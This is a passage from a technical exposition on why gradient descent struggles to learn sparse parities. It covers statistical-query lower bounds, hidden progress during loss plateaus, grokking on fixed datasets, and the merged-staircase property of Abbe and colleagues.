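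This calculation is for one weight, but a network with 300 hidden units and 100 inputs gets 30,000 averages in every step. The bound limits the total work, which is the number of steps times the number of weights. If each average counts as a separate query with τ = 0.1, a single step could in principle test three million parities, so for k = 3 the bound puts no limit on the number of steps. For k = 10 there are about 1.7 × 10^13 candidates, and the same network needs at least 5.8 million steps. Barak and colleagues state that with a constant level of noise, gradient descent on any architecture takes at least d^Ω(k) computational steps, where Ω(k) stands for an exponent at least proportional to k. In their experiments with small d and k, SGD found the bits through a gradual change in the weights that isn't visible in the loss.

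The argument so far applies to a hidden parity chosen at random, but in practice a network is trained on one particular parity. Abbe and Sandon use symmetry to extend the argument to this case. If the initial weights are random and their distribution stays the same when the input bits are renumbered, a particular set of k bits is as hard to learn as a random one.

They also give an experiment in which training fails even though the examples contain enough information to determine the rule. Each image is a grid of 13 × 13 squares, each black with probability ½, and the label indicates whether the number of black squares is even or odd. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained on 1,000 images for up to 80 passes, fitted its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would need about 180 of the images to find the rule. This parity involves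 all 169 squares, so it is much harder to learn from averages than a parity of three bits out of 100. One failed run on a small network proves little, but the result matches the theory's prediction.

### Where the match is loose

The proof allowed the reply to every query to be 0, whereas the error in a real minibatch average depends on the examples in the batch, so in exact arithmetic it carries information about them. With a batch of one, the change in the weights can reveal almost the whole example, and a suitably wired network could store it. Abbe and Sandon argue that exact SGD can learn parities of any size from a carefully chosen starting point, because the network can be set up to emulate another algorithm, such as one that solves linear equations.

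Their impossibility results therefore assume either that a little random noise enters each gradient or that the procedure can keep only a limited amount of memory from each example. The proofs compare training on the parity with training on coin-flip labels. If the noise hides the small difference between the two sets of gradients, the two runs end with nearly the same distribution of weights, so the network trained on the parity, like the one trained on coin flips, predicts little better than chance.

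When the hidden parity can be any subset of the bits, gradient noise exponentially small in d is enough to make gradient descent fail. This is far less noise than ordinary batches produce. Abbe and Sandon point out that Gaussian elimination would still work with label noise this small. So gradient descent's difficulty with parities is separate from the conjectured hardness of learning them from noisy labels, although in both cases the computation needed grows like d to a multiple of k. Abbe and Sandon also claim that with the usual random initial weights, gradient descent fails even without added noise.

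For a fixed k, d^k is a polynomial in d, and Abbe and Sandon note that gradient descent can learn a k-bit parity if the network's first layer already computes all the k-bit monomials. Failure in their sense, where no polynomial number of steps is enough, requires k to increase with d.

### Why this is not P versus NP

The P versus NP problem, which Maier (2026) describes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. As of late November 2026 there was no public proof either way. Learning a noiseless parity is no evidence that P and NP differ, because although finding the parity by trial is much slower than checking a proposed one against 25 examples, elimination finds it quickly. The query bound holds whichever way P versus NP turns out, because its proof uses only Parseval's theorem.

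Many other lower bounds in computer science depend on an unproved assumption. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on at most three variables each. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis in October with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found, and OpenAI announced a refutation in the same week. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider observes that the result removes the premise of every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis. He also calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so nothing changes for inputs of practical size.

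A new algorithm could refute the conjecture about noisy sparse parities, but not the query bound, which covers only algorithms that rely on averages. Elimination uses more than averages, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

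## Hidden progress towards a sparse parity

The query bound sets a minimum on the work gradient descent needs, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training comes close to that minimum or what the weights do while the loss is flat. Barak and colleagues studied both questions by training about a hundred million small networks and solving the training equations of a simplified one. On small problems, SGD found the hidden bits in a number of steps that grew as a power of d, with an exponent roughly proportional to k.

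### What the networks could learn

The main experiments used 15 configurations. Six were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, whose curve σ(z) was either the ReLU, which equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise, or the power z^k. Eight had a single hidden unit with an oscillating curve such as a sine wave. One such unit can compute a parity, because each −1 among the hidden bits lowers their sum by 2, and a curve with the right wavelength changes sign at every step of 2. The last configuration, the PolyNet, multiplies k weighted sums of the input bits together.

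Barak and colleagues trained all of these with d = 10, 20 and 30 and k = 2, 3 and 4. They also varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024, the loss function and the distribution of the starting weights. For each combination they ran 25 trials and tried four step sizes. A trial succeeded if the network classified 8,192 random strings without error within 100,000 steps. In every combination, at least 20% of the trials succeeded at the best step size. A transformer learned the parities too, but it needed batches of at least 16 and a different training rule, Adam.

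This standard is lenient, since four runs in five could fail, although failures were much rarer at larger batch sizes. The problems are also small. There are only 27,405 parities on four of 30 bits, so guessing one at random at each step would nearly always find the right one within 100,000 steps, and success alone doesn't show that SGD does better than guessing.

### Why SGD is not guessing

Four observations are evidence against the idea that SGD, as Barak and colleagues put it, "stumbles in the dark". One is that the training time depends strongly on k. Nothing in these networks or their starting weights favours functions of few bits, and the chance that random weights land near a correct solution is exponentially small in d. A random search through the weights would therefore take time exponential in d, even for k = 2, but the measured times grew like a power of d.

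Barak and colleagues also ran a million trials without a single lucky success near the start. A blind search has the same chance of success at every step, so about 7% of its runs, or nearly 70,000 in a million, would finish in under a tenth of the median time.

When Barak and colleagues repeated training from the same starting weights with different random batches, the loss curves and waiting times were similar, but new starting weights changed them a lot. In a blind search, waiting times would vary as much between runs with the same starting weights as between runs with different ones.

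Finally, the power law breaks down as d grows. The exponent gets worse, whereas for a random search through the subsets it would stay the same. The worsening exponent also means that the near-optimal growth holds only for small inputs, at least with a constant step size. Barak and colleagues suggest that this happens because the weights drift away from their starting point, where the signal is, before SGD has seen enough examples to pick the signal out.

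They tested two further alternatives. If training were a search, a wider network would run more searches in parallel and finish sooner. For k = 3 and d = 30, 40 and 50, they tried up to three million hidden units, and beyond a moderate width the typical number of steps stopped falling. Extra width mainly removed the slowest runs. Training could also, in principle, implicitly perform Gaussian elimination, but that method fails when the labels are noisy. Networks with 100 hidden units still learned a three-bit parity on 50 bits when noise flipped 49% of the labels. Noise at that level shrinks every correlation with the label to 2% of its size, so a learner that works from averages can still succeed but needs about 2,500 times as many examples.

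### A signal in the first gradient

The signal comes from the average gradient at the starting weights. Consider a single ReLU unit with no offset and all d input weights equal to 1, so that z is the sum of the bits. Let the loss be −y·f(x), the correlation loss, which falls as the output agrees more with the label. The gradient on weight i is then minus the average of

y · xi · h(x)

where h(x), the slope of the ReLU, is 1 if the sum of the bits is positive and 0 if it is negative.

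If xi is one of the hidden bits, it appears twice in y·xi and cancels, which leaves the product of the other k − 1 hidden bits. If xi is irrelevant, y·xi is a product of k + 1 bits. So each gradient is, up to its sign, the coefficient of one monomial in the expansion of h, and that monomial has k − 1 bits if xi is hidden and k + 1 if it is irrelevant.

The function h treats all bits alike, so its coefficients depend only on the number of bits in the monomial. Larger monomials mostly have smaller coefficients, because there are more of them and Parseval's theorem fixes the sum of the squares. On 101 bits there are 166,650 three-bit monomials and about 79 million five-bit ones. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two sizes of coefficient the Fourier gap, after another name for the monomial expansion. In this example an exact formula gives the coefficients, since h is ½ plus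 half the majority vote of the bits. For d = 101:

| Hidden bits k | Gradient on a hidden bit | Gradient on an irrelevant bit | Ratio | Examples until the error is as small as the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.00040 | 99 | 320 |
| 4 | 0.00040 | 0.000012 | 32 | 3.1 million |
| 6 | 0.000012 | 0.00000065 | 19 | 3.2 billion |

The last column is based on the error of an average over n examples, which is about 0.7/√n here. The gap shrinks like d^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows like d^(k−1), with an extra factor of log d to rank all the bits reliably. With that many examples, a learner could compute one gradient, pick the k largest entries and stop.

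The query argument gave a total of about d^k examples, d times as many, because it assumed fresh examples for each answer. Here each example contributes to d averages.

The gradient of the single unit contains no signal when k is odd. Flipping every input bit flips the majority vote, so monomials with an even number of bits have coefficient zero, and for odd k both k − 1 and k + 1 are even. A non-zero offset in the unit breaks this symmetry, which is one reason the networks in the experiments have offsets.

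If each weight starts at +1 or −1 at random, the coefficients change sign but keep their size. No such formula covers starting weights drawn from a normal or uniform distribution, so Barak and colleagues computed the gaps exactly for 15 input bits by summing over all 32,768 strings. These gaps were often about as large as those for equal weights. They also found that a sine unit's gap tended to grow during training, which their theory does not explain.

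### Slow growth, then a sudden drop

The Fourier gap explains how SGD can find the bits, but not why the loss stays flat and then falls. To explain this, Barak and colleagues analysed the disjoint-PolyNet, which divides the input bits into k equal groups, takes a weighted sum of the bits in each group and multiplies the k sums. The analysis assumes that each group contains exactly one hidden bit.

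With the correlation loss, the average gradient on every irrelevant weight is exactly zero. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If they all start at the same positive value w, they stay equal, and

w′ = w^(k−1)

where w′ is the rate of change of w. For k = 3 the equation is w′ = w², which means that 1/w falls by 1 in every unit of time. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 100 − 10 = 90 units. Going from 0.1 to 1 takes 10 − 1 = 9, and one more unit takes w to infinity.

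Accuracy depends on how w compares with the noise from the irrelevant weights, which stay at their starting values and add a random amount to each sum. If w is measured in multiples of the typical size of that noise, a start at 0.01 corresponds to groups of about 10,000 bits with weights of ±1. For k = 3, treating the noise as a bell curve gives:

| Relevant weight w, in multiples of the noise | Time | Accuracy |
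|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 50.03% |
| 1 | 99 | 66% |
| 3 | 99.7 | 99.6% |

By time 90 the relevant weight has grown tenfold, but the accuracy has risen by only 0.03 percentage points. The answer is correct only when all three sums have the right sign or exactly two have the wrong one, so while each sum is only slightly better than a coin flip, their product is almost useless. The error stays above 49% for about 97% of the training time. Barak and colleagues prove more generally that, for k ≥ 3, this share approaches 100% as the groups get larger. The share is smaller in small problems. With groups of 100 bits, w starts at 0.1 and the share is about 71%.

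The value of k affects how the waiting time is divided between early and late growth. For k = 2 the equation is w′ = w, as in the two-weight example of a saddle point, and each tenfold increase in w takes the same 2.3 units of time. For k = 4, w takes 4,950 units to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 and 49.5 to grow from 0.1 to 1.

The theorem covers only the half of random starts in which the relevant weights have a positive product. In the other half, these weights shrink instead of growing. The calculation's time units also assume exact average gradients. With real batches, the step size has to be small enough to average out the noise, and the corresponding theorem for SGD gives an upper bound of about (d/k)^(2k−1) steps, even with one example per step.

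In the experiments with 1,000 hidden units and the activation function z^k, large batches removed the plateau, and the error fell steadily from the start. ReLU networks had a plateau at every batch size tested. Barak and colleagues leave the reason for this difference open.

### What the theorems require

Their theorem for ordinary two-layer networks covers much less than their experiments. It requires an even k, starting weights of ±1 and a batch of about d^k examples. In the first step, a weight decay of 1 erases the starting weights and leaves only the gradient, in which the hidden bits already stand out. After that, training adjusts only the output weights. The short statement of the theorem gives a number of steps that doesn't depend on d, but the full statement has a factor that grows with d. The proof shows that the signal in the first gradient is large enough to use, but it doesn't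 explain how SGD with a batch of one collects the same signal over thousands of steps while the weights move.

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, reduced the total number of examples to about d^(k−1) by changing the training rule. Their version of SGD replaces each entry of the gradient by its sign, or by 0 if its magnitude is below a threshold. Weight decay also shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step. In about half of the hidden units, the gradient update exactly cancels the decay on the hidden bits, so those weights stay at ±1. All other weights shrink towards zero. With d = 100, k = 3 and a step size of 0.1, they reach a hundred-millionth of their starting size in about 184 steps. The relevant weights therefore never have to grow, unlike in the disjoint-PolyNet.

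Each example contributes to d averages in each of roughly 2^k hidden units, so the total number of queries is about d^k, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and k = 3, with a few hundred hidden units, those factors multiply the batch size in the proof by roughly a million. Much smaller batches worked in practice. With d = 16 and k = 3, Kou and colleagues used batches of 256, which is d², and averaged 97.8% accuracy over ten runs. The network's output weights are fixed, and its activation function is z^k, so its designer has to know k in advance.

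The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

| | Input | Starting weights | Batch size | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues, theorem for two-layer networks | even k, odd d | ±1 | d^k | d^(k+1) |
| Barak and colleagues, theorem for the disjoint-PolyNet | one hidden bit in each group | ±1 | any | (d/k)^(2k−1) with batches of one |
| Kou and colleagues, theorem | k up to about √d | ±1 | d^(k−1) | d^(k−1) |
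| Barak and colleagues, experiments | d up to 30, k up to 4 | three distributions | 1 to 1,024 | up to 100,000 batches |

A wider network can also learn from less data, a tradeoff that Edelman, Goel and colleagues analyse in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning* (2023).

None of these theorems covers deeper networks. A three-layer network with the activation function z² can represent a parity of four bits as a parity of two smaller parities. If each layer were trained separately, the first layer's average gradient would be exactly zero, because a product of two bits has no correlation with a product of four. Yet when Barak and colleagues trained all the layers together, every run in a small set of experiments, with d up to 30 and k up to 4, reached full accuracy within 20,000 steps.

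### Measuring the progress

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any quantity, computed from the current state of training, that helps predict how long the rest will take. This requirement is weak, since the number of candidates already checked would qualify for a program that checks candidate parities in a fixed order. A useful progress measure should also help explain the mechanism.

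The Fourier gap meets that standard, but computing it requires knowing the hidden bits. Barak and colleagues therefore also tracked weight movement, the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value. An irrelevant weight does a random walk, so its distance grows like the square root of the number of steps, whereas a relevant weight drifts steadily and its distance eventually grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the experiments, weight movement rose well above what random walks alone would produce while the loss was still flat.

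The warning can come only after training has used enough examples for the drift to overtake the random walk, about three million for k = 4 and d = 101. Before that, the largest movement looks like noise, even though the drift is there from the first step. In the plots of individual weights, the loss fell only after the relevant weights had outgrown all the others. Barak and colleagues didn't test how accurately weight movement predicts the time of the drop.

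Other progress measures have a more basic limitation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers typically work out the trained network's mechanism, derive a measure from it and then apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. This can show that progress was gradual, but it gives no warning to someone who doesn't yet know what the network will learn.

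Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tried to avoid this problem with measures that use only the labels. They track a network's final linear layer separately from the layers before it. One measure is the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the output of the earlier layers. Another is the smallest number of random dimensions in which a flat boundary can still separate the classes. Across several tasks, including a three-bit parity on 40 bits, the earlier layers improved slowly and continuously before test accuracy rose, while the final layer fitted the training examples much faster. These results support the picture of gradual progress with measures that were not designed for parities.

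*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a network that sees two integers and decides whether both are even or both odd. Known progress measures, adapted to this task, gave little warning that the test loss would fall. One began to fall only about 50 passes through the data before the test loss did, weight movement levelled off early, and a third changed at the same time as the test loss. The task has no hidden subset of bits to find, so the result is weak evidence about sparse parities, but it shows that a progress measure can fail when applied to a similar-looking problem.

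A smooth loss curve can hide sudden changes, just as a flat one can hide gradual progress. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), a network learned many sparse parities at once. The loss on each parity dropped sharply but at a different time, so the drop in the weighted total was 22.6 times as broad as the median individual drop. Some tasks combined two parities with a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. The loss on one of these tasks paused at almost exactly half a bit, the expected value when the network has learned only one of the two parities. Half the time that parity is 0, which determines the output, and the other half the output is a coin flip. The loss collapsed when the network learned the second parity, which other tasks also used. A plateau can therefore mean that the network has learned part of a task, and its height can be used to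 identify which part is missing.

### Delayed generalisation on a fixed dataset

When a network trains on fresh examples of a sparse parity, as in the experiments so far, it has nothing to memorise. With repeated passes over a small fixed dataset, it can fit the training examples long before it finds the hidden bits, which produces grokking. Barak and colleagues saw this at intermediate dataset sizes. With plenty of examples, training and test error fell together, and with too few the network never generalised. Stronger weight decay let networks generalise from fewer examples, but too much made training fail altogether.

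Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 examples, with d = 40 and k = 3. That is more than the 21 or so examples that would single out one of the 9,880 candidates, but fewer than the roughly d² = 1,600 needed according to the first-gradient argument. To find out which hidden units mattered, they removed the units with the smallest input weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Before test accuracy jumped, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, six units were enough in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. The weights of these units began to grow rapidly shortly before the jump, while most of the others decayed.

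A network with one detector for each pattern of three bits has eight units, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six. A network with four units can compute the same parity, but none of the five runs produced one. This suggests, though from only five runs, that training with weight decay doesn't necessarily end at the smallest network that solves the task.

Recent results differ on whether the delay occurs at all. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks did grok sparse parities, and weight decay determined the overall size of the weights when they did. Changing the learning rate fourfold changed the waiting time by about a factor of four but that size by only about 3%, as expected if the weights had to shrink or grow to a fixed size and the learning rate set only the speed. But in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), 15 runs on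 three-bit parities with 20, 30 and 40 input bits showed no delay. Networks generalised at the same time as they memorised, or earlier. The paper's theory predicts a delay only when memorising requires much larger weights than generalising, and in these runs the final weights were larger than the memorising ones. These runs used a different optimiser, AdamW, with strong weight decay. Since the parities were of the same kind, the delay seems to depend on the training setup and the dataset.

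The delay after memorising is also different from the search for the hidden bits. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses the delay in a model inspired by sparse parity, but the model receives the correct feature as an input, which removes the search. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, shortened the delay on sparse parities considerably by rescaling each layer's gradient so that training moves equally fast in all the gradient's main directions. Their simplest model has no hidden subset either. Its data have a strong feature and a weak one, and the delay grows as the weak feature gets weaker.

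### The local learning coefficient of a parity

There appear to be no published measurements of λ during training on a sparse parity, although the flat stretch in the loss would be a good place to test whether λ changes first. The nearest work is on other problems. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses λ to explain grokking in networks whose hidden units square their input. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) covers modular arithmetic and several toy models. Its estimates of λ for models that fit polynomials were lower than the theory predicted.

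For the disjoint-PolyNet with squared loss, we can work out λ at the solution by hand. Each of the k sums must equal its hidden bit times some constant, and the constants must multiply to 1. A small weight on any of the d − k irrelevant bits raises the loss in proportion to the square of that weight. So does a small change in the product of the constants. The remaining k − 1 directions, in which one constant grows and another shrinks to compensate, leave the output unchanged. The data therefore determine d − k + 1 parameters, and

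λ = (d − k + 1)/2

With 30 input bits, λ is 14.5 for k = 2, 14 for k = 3 and 13 for k = 5, so the five-bit parity is slightly simpler than the two-bit one by this measure. But for the same values of k, the number of steps in the theorem for SGD, (d/k)^(2k−1), rises from about 3,400 to 100,000 and then to 10 million.

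## The merged-staircase property

Gradient descent can find the bits of a staircase function one after another, but it has to find the bits of a parity all together. Emmanuel Abbe and several co-authors studied which functions can be learned one step at a time. For two-layer networks, they found a simple condition that separates, with few exceptions, the functions that training can learn using a number of examples proportional to d from those it can't.

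### The staircase property of 2021

Abbe and colleagues introduced the staircase property in 2021. A function has it if every monomial of two or more bits contains another monomial of the same function that is exactly one bit shorter. In z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3, for example, the last monomial contains z1z2, which contains z1. They proved that a deep network can learn any such function in time and with a number of examples that grow only polynomially with d and the number of monomials.

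The proof uses an unusual network in which each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of its inputs. Squaring allows a unit to multiply two bits, because (z1 + z2)²/2 − 1 = z1z2. The connections are so sparse that a unit almost never receives more than two non-zero signals. Training adjusts the units one at a time, layer by layer.

When the target is the three-bit staircase, a unit that receives only z2 stays at zero, because z2 alone is uncorrelated with the target. The first unit that receives z1 learns to output it, which leaves an error of z1z2 + z1z2z3. A later unit that receives z1 from that unit and z2 from the input can reduce the error by outputting z1z2, and another unit multiplies that output by z3. If the target were z1z2z3 alone, no product of two inputs would correlate with it, and every unit would stay at zero.

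The more standard five-layer network that Abbe and colleagues trained on the ten-bit staircase also learned its monomials from shortest to longest. But their theorem didn't cover that network, give an exponent for the polynomial, or settle whether functions without the property are hard to learn. They only conjectured that gradient descent on networks without a purpose-built design would fail to learn a staircase with its lower steps missing.

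### The definition and some cases

The 2022 paper by Abbe and colleagues relaxed the condition. A function has the merged-staircase property if its monomials have an order in which each one contains at most one bit that no earlier monomial contains. If S1, S2 and so on are the sets of bits in the monomials, the condition is

|Si \ (S1 ∪ … ∪ Si−1)| ≤ 1 for every i

The earlier bits can come from several different monomials, which explains the word "merged".

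The test for the merged-staircase property starts with an empty list of known bits. Each step picks one of the function's remaining monomials with at most one unknown bit and adds that bit, if there is one, to the list. The function has the property if every monomial is picked. If the test stops early, no other order would have worked, because adding bits to the list never disqualifies a monomial.

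| Function | New bits, in the best order | Merged-staircase property | 2021 staircase property |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| z1 + z2 + z1z2z3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | no |
| z1 + z2 + z3 + z4 + z1z2z3z4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | yes | no |
| z1 + z1z2z3 | 1, 2 | no | no |
| z1 + z1z2 + z3z4 | 1, 1, 2 | no | no |
| z1z2 | 2 | no | no |

The function z1 + z2 + z1z2z3 does not have the older staircase property because it has no two-bit monomial. It has the merged-staircase property because z1 and z2 already appear in earlier monomials, so z1z2z3 adds only one new bit, z3.

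The property depends on which monomials are present, not on the size of their coefficients. The function 0.01z1 + z1z2 has it and z1z2 does not, although their values never differ by more than 0.01.

### The theorem and the mean-field regime

The main result of the 2022 paper applies to online SGD on two-layer networks, where the inputs are d uniformly random bits and the target depends on a fixed number k of them. Abbe and colleagues call a function strongly learnable if a number of examples proportional to d is enough to reach any desired error, wherever the relevant bits are. The factor of proportionality may depend on the function and the error, but not on d. They prove that a function without the merged-staircase property is never strongly learnable, and that a function with the property is strongly learnable for almost every choice of its weights.

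Both halves assume the mean-field regime, in which the network's output is the average of the hidden units' contributions instead of their sum. When there are very many units, each one has little effect on the output and changes in response to the whole network's error. It is then enough to track how the weights are distributed across the units. If the steps are also small, the randomness of the examples averages out and the distribution changes smoothly, according to a differential equation.

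The weights move far in this regime, so the network can learn which bits matter. In the linear regime, by contrast, the weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear method.

The number of examples needed depends on the training time T, which is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. With batches of B examples, the step size can be at most about B/d, because larger steps let noise build up in the d weights of each unit. At that step size, training for time T takes about T·d/B steps, or T·d examples. So if the network can learn a function in a time that does not grow with d, it can do so from a number of examples proportional to d.

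The equation becomes even simpler for large d. Every first-layer weight starts at a size of about 1/√d, so the weights on the relevant bits start closer to 0 as d grows. The weights on the irrelevant bits are just as small, but there are so many that together they add noise of constant size to each unit's sum. Each unit is then described by its k relevant weights, its output weight and the size of its noise, which makes k + 2 numbers. Abbe and colleagues prove that a function is strongly learnable exactly when this system, with all its relevant weights starting at 0, can bring the error as close to 0 as desired.

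The approximation also works at moderate sizes. Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 100 hidden units on the four-bit staircase with d = 100, in batches of 150. The error, averaged over ten runs, stayed close to the solution of the equation until training converged.

### The deadlock

The simplest function without the property is z1z2. Let u1 and u2 be one hidden unit's weights on z1 and z2, and a its output weight. By the update rule for first-layer weights, u1 changes on average at the rate

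a · average of (z1z2 − f) · σ′ · z1

where f is again the network's output and σ′ the slope of the unit's curve. At the start, every unit has u1 = u2 = 0, so neither f nor σ′ depends on z1 or z2. The label contributes z1z2 · z1 = z2, which averages to zero, and f·z1 also averages to zero. So u1 doesn't move, and by the same argument neither does u2.

Now suppose that both weights are slightly different from zero. The slope σ′ then varies a little with u1z1 + u2z2, and to a first approximation

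u1′ = a·c·u2 and u2′ = a·c·u1

where u1′ and u2′ are the rates of change and c is the average of the curve's second derivative. Each weight can grow only if the other is already non-zero.

In a real network d is finite, so the weights don't start at exactly 0. In about half of the hidden units, the signs make the two weights reinforce each other and grow exponentially, like the relevant weights of the disjoint-PolyNet for k = 2. If a·c = 1, growing from 1/√d to about 1 takes 2.3 units of time for d = 100 and 6.9 for d = 1,000,000. The time grows like log d, so no fixed time is enough for every d. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that learning functions like this one takes on the order of d log d examples, which is only slightly too many for strong learnability.

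Training on z1 + z1z2z3 gets stuck one step later. The weight u1 grows, but u2 and u3 both stay at zero because neither can grow while the other is zero. The error starts at 2 and falls towards 1 as the network learns z1, but it can't go below 1.

The general proof works in the same way. Any monomial that the test procedure never adds contains at least two bits that remain unknown. Abbe and colleagues show that the weights on unknown bits change at a rate at most proportional to the largest of those weights, so if they are all 0, they stay at 0. The network then never learns the missing monomials, and its error is at least the sum of those monomials' squared weights. The proof holds for any step sizes, with or without weight decay, and for any curve σ that is bounded and smooth enough.

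### How a one-bit term breaks the deadlock

Adding z1 to the target z1z2 contributes z1 · z1 = 1 to the rate of change of u1, so u1 starts growing immediately. The rate for u2 contains the average of z1 · σ′, which is zero at first. Once u1 is non-zero, σ′ varies with z1, so this average becomes non-zero and u2 starts to grow too.

The same happens with each further step of a staircase. For z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3, suppose that a and the first three derivatives of σ at zero all equal 1. Then, for short times, ignoring the noise and the network's own output,

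u1 ≈ T, u2 ≈ T²/2, u3 ≈ T⁴/8

The weight u2 grows at a rate proportional to u1, and u3 grows at a rate proportional to the product u1u2. At T = 0.5 the three weights are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.008. So the network learns the bits in the order of the staircase, although it trains on the whole function from the beginning.

This mechanism requires non-zero derivatives of σ at zero, so the theorem for plain staircases assumes that σ and its first k derivatives are all non-zero there. An ordinary sigmoid does not meet this condition because its second derivative at zero is 0. Abbe and colleagues used a horizontally shifted sigmoid in their simulations.

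To complete the proof, the two layers are trained separately. The first-layer weights grow for a short time while the output weights stay fixed at random values between −1 and 1. Because the output weights differ from unit to unit, the first-layer weights grow differently too. The units then respond differently enough to the 2^k patterns of the relevant bits that training the output weights, which is a linear problem, brings the error to zero.

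### Why the property is only nearly sufficient

Some functions have the merged-staircase property and still can't be learned in this regime. One example that Abbe and colleagues give is

z1 + z2 + z1z3 + z2z4

Each of the four monomials adds one new bit, but the function stays the same if we swap z1 with z2 and z3 with z4 at the same time. All four weights of a hidden unit start at 0. As long as u1 = u2 and u3 = u4, the equations for u1 and u2 are identical, and so are those for u3 and u4. Both equalities therefore hold at all times, in every unit.

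A network of such units depends on z3 and z4 only through their sum, so it must give z1z3 and z1z4 the same weight, although the target contains z1z3 but not z1z4. The best it can do is give z1z3, z1z4, z2z3 and z2z4 a weight of ½ each. Each of these weights is then wrong by ½, so the error is at least 4 · ¼ = 1, compared with 4 at the start.

Small differences between the target's coefficients break the symmetry. In one simulation by Abbe and colleagues, the equation never reached zero error on z1 + z2 + z3 + z1z2z3, but it did when they changed the coefficients of z2 and z3 to 0.99 and 1.01. Training learns z1 + z2 without difficulty, even though it is also symmetric, because a solution with equal weights exists.

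The theorem for general functions is therefore about weights chosen at random. For any set of monomials with the property, the weights for which learning fails have probability zero under any continuous distribution. The theorem can't settle the case of z1 + z2 + z1z2z3 with all weights equal to 1, for example, because a single choice of weights has probability zero. This limitation matters because people tend to write down functions with equal weights, and Abbe and colleagues note that symmetric functions come up naturally in applications. The theorem also doesn't give a single bound that holds for all almost symmetric functions. By continuity, the closer the weights are to a symmetric choice that fails, the longer the network stays near the failed solution.

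Plain staircases, which are functions of the form α1z1 + α2z1z2 + … with non-zero weights, are an exception. They have no such symmetry, and the theorem covers all of them. For other functions, the proof uses a polynomial of degree 2^(8k) as the curve σ, or about 17 million for three relevant bits. Abbe and colleagues extend the result to more ordinary smooth curves, under a technical condition.

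### The limits of the theorem

The theorem requires fair coin flips. If each bit is +1 three times out of four, we can write it as ½ plus a centred bit x̃ that averages to zero. The parity of two such bits is

x1x2 = ¼ + ½x̃1 + ½x̃2 + x̃1x̃2

so in terms of the centred bits it is a merged staircase. The 2021 paper by Abbe and colleagues points out that sparse parities of biased bits are staircase functions, and sketches, without a full proof, how its own theorem would extend to them. Whether a function has the property therefore depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the function.

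The number of relevant bits, k, also has to stay fixed while d grows, because the number of examples the proof requires rises very quickly with k. For a plain staircase, it is d times a factor that is doubly exponential in k. For general functions with the property, the factor is triply exponential. Part of the reason is that the proof follows the weights only at short times. Each new bit of a staircase doubles the power of T, so the weight on the tenth bit grows like T^512, which at T = 0.5 is about 10^−154. Abbe and colleagues think that the true factor for two layers is a single exponential. They prove such a bound only for functions that contain every one-bit monomial, with sufficiently distinct weights, and only with a specially designed curve.

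When k is large, a function with the merged-staircase property may be hard to learn even after the network has found the relevant bits. The 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues gives the example of a weighted sum of k single bits plus the parity of a known subset of them. The single-bit terms reveal all the relevant bits early in training, but the network must still fit a parity of perhaps dozens of bits.

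Deeper networks can do better on some functions of many bits. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study functions in which each long monomial is the product of a few shorter ones. With eight bits, one such function is a weighted sum of the four pairs x1x2, x3x4, x5x6 and x7x8, the two products of neighbouring pairs, and the product of all eight bits. Each layer can then multiply pairs of features from the layer below. They prove that a network whose depth grows like log d can learn these functions in polynomial time when a special procedure trains it one layer at a time. For large d, no network of fixed depth can even approximate them if its activation functions are smooth, its width is polynomial in d and its weights are not too large. The merged-staircase property misses this structure because it counts only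 the new bits in each monomial, and x1x2 already adds two, which is more than the property allows.

Finally, the theorem gives no waiting time for the functions it excludes. The differential equation is accurate only for a training time that stays bounded as d grows, and so for about d examples. The 2022 paper by Abbe and colleagues also includes longer simulations, with d = 100. On z1 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4, where the step z1z2 is missing, the equation stayed stuck, but SGD escaped after about 10,000 examples. With z1z2z3 missing as well, SGD took about 250,000. Abbe and colleagues write these numbers as d² and d^2.7, but one value of d can't show how the waiting time grows. Their 2023 paper addresses that question by replacing the yes-or-no property with a number, the leap complexity, which is the largest number of new bits that any monomial must add under the best ordering.

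## Leap complexity and learning in stages

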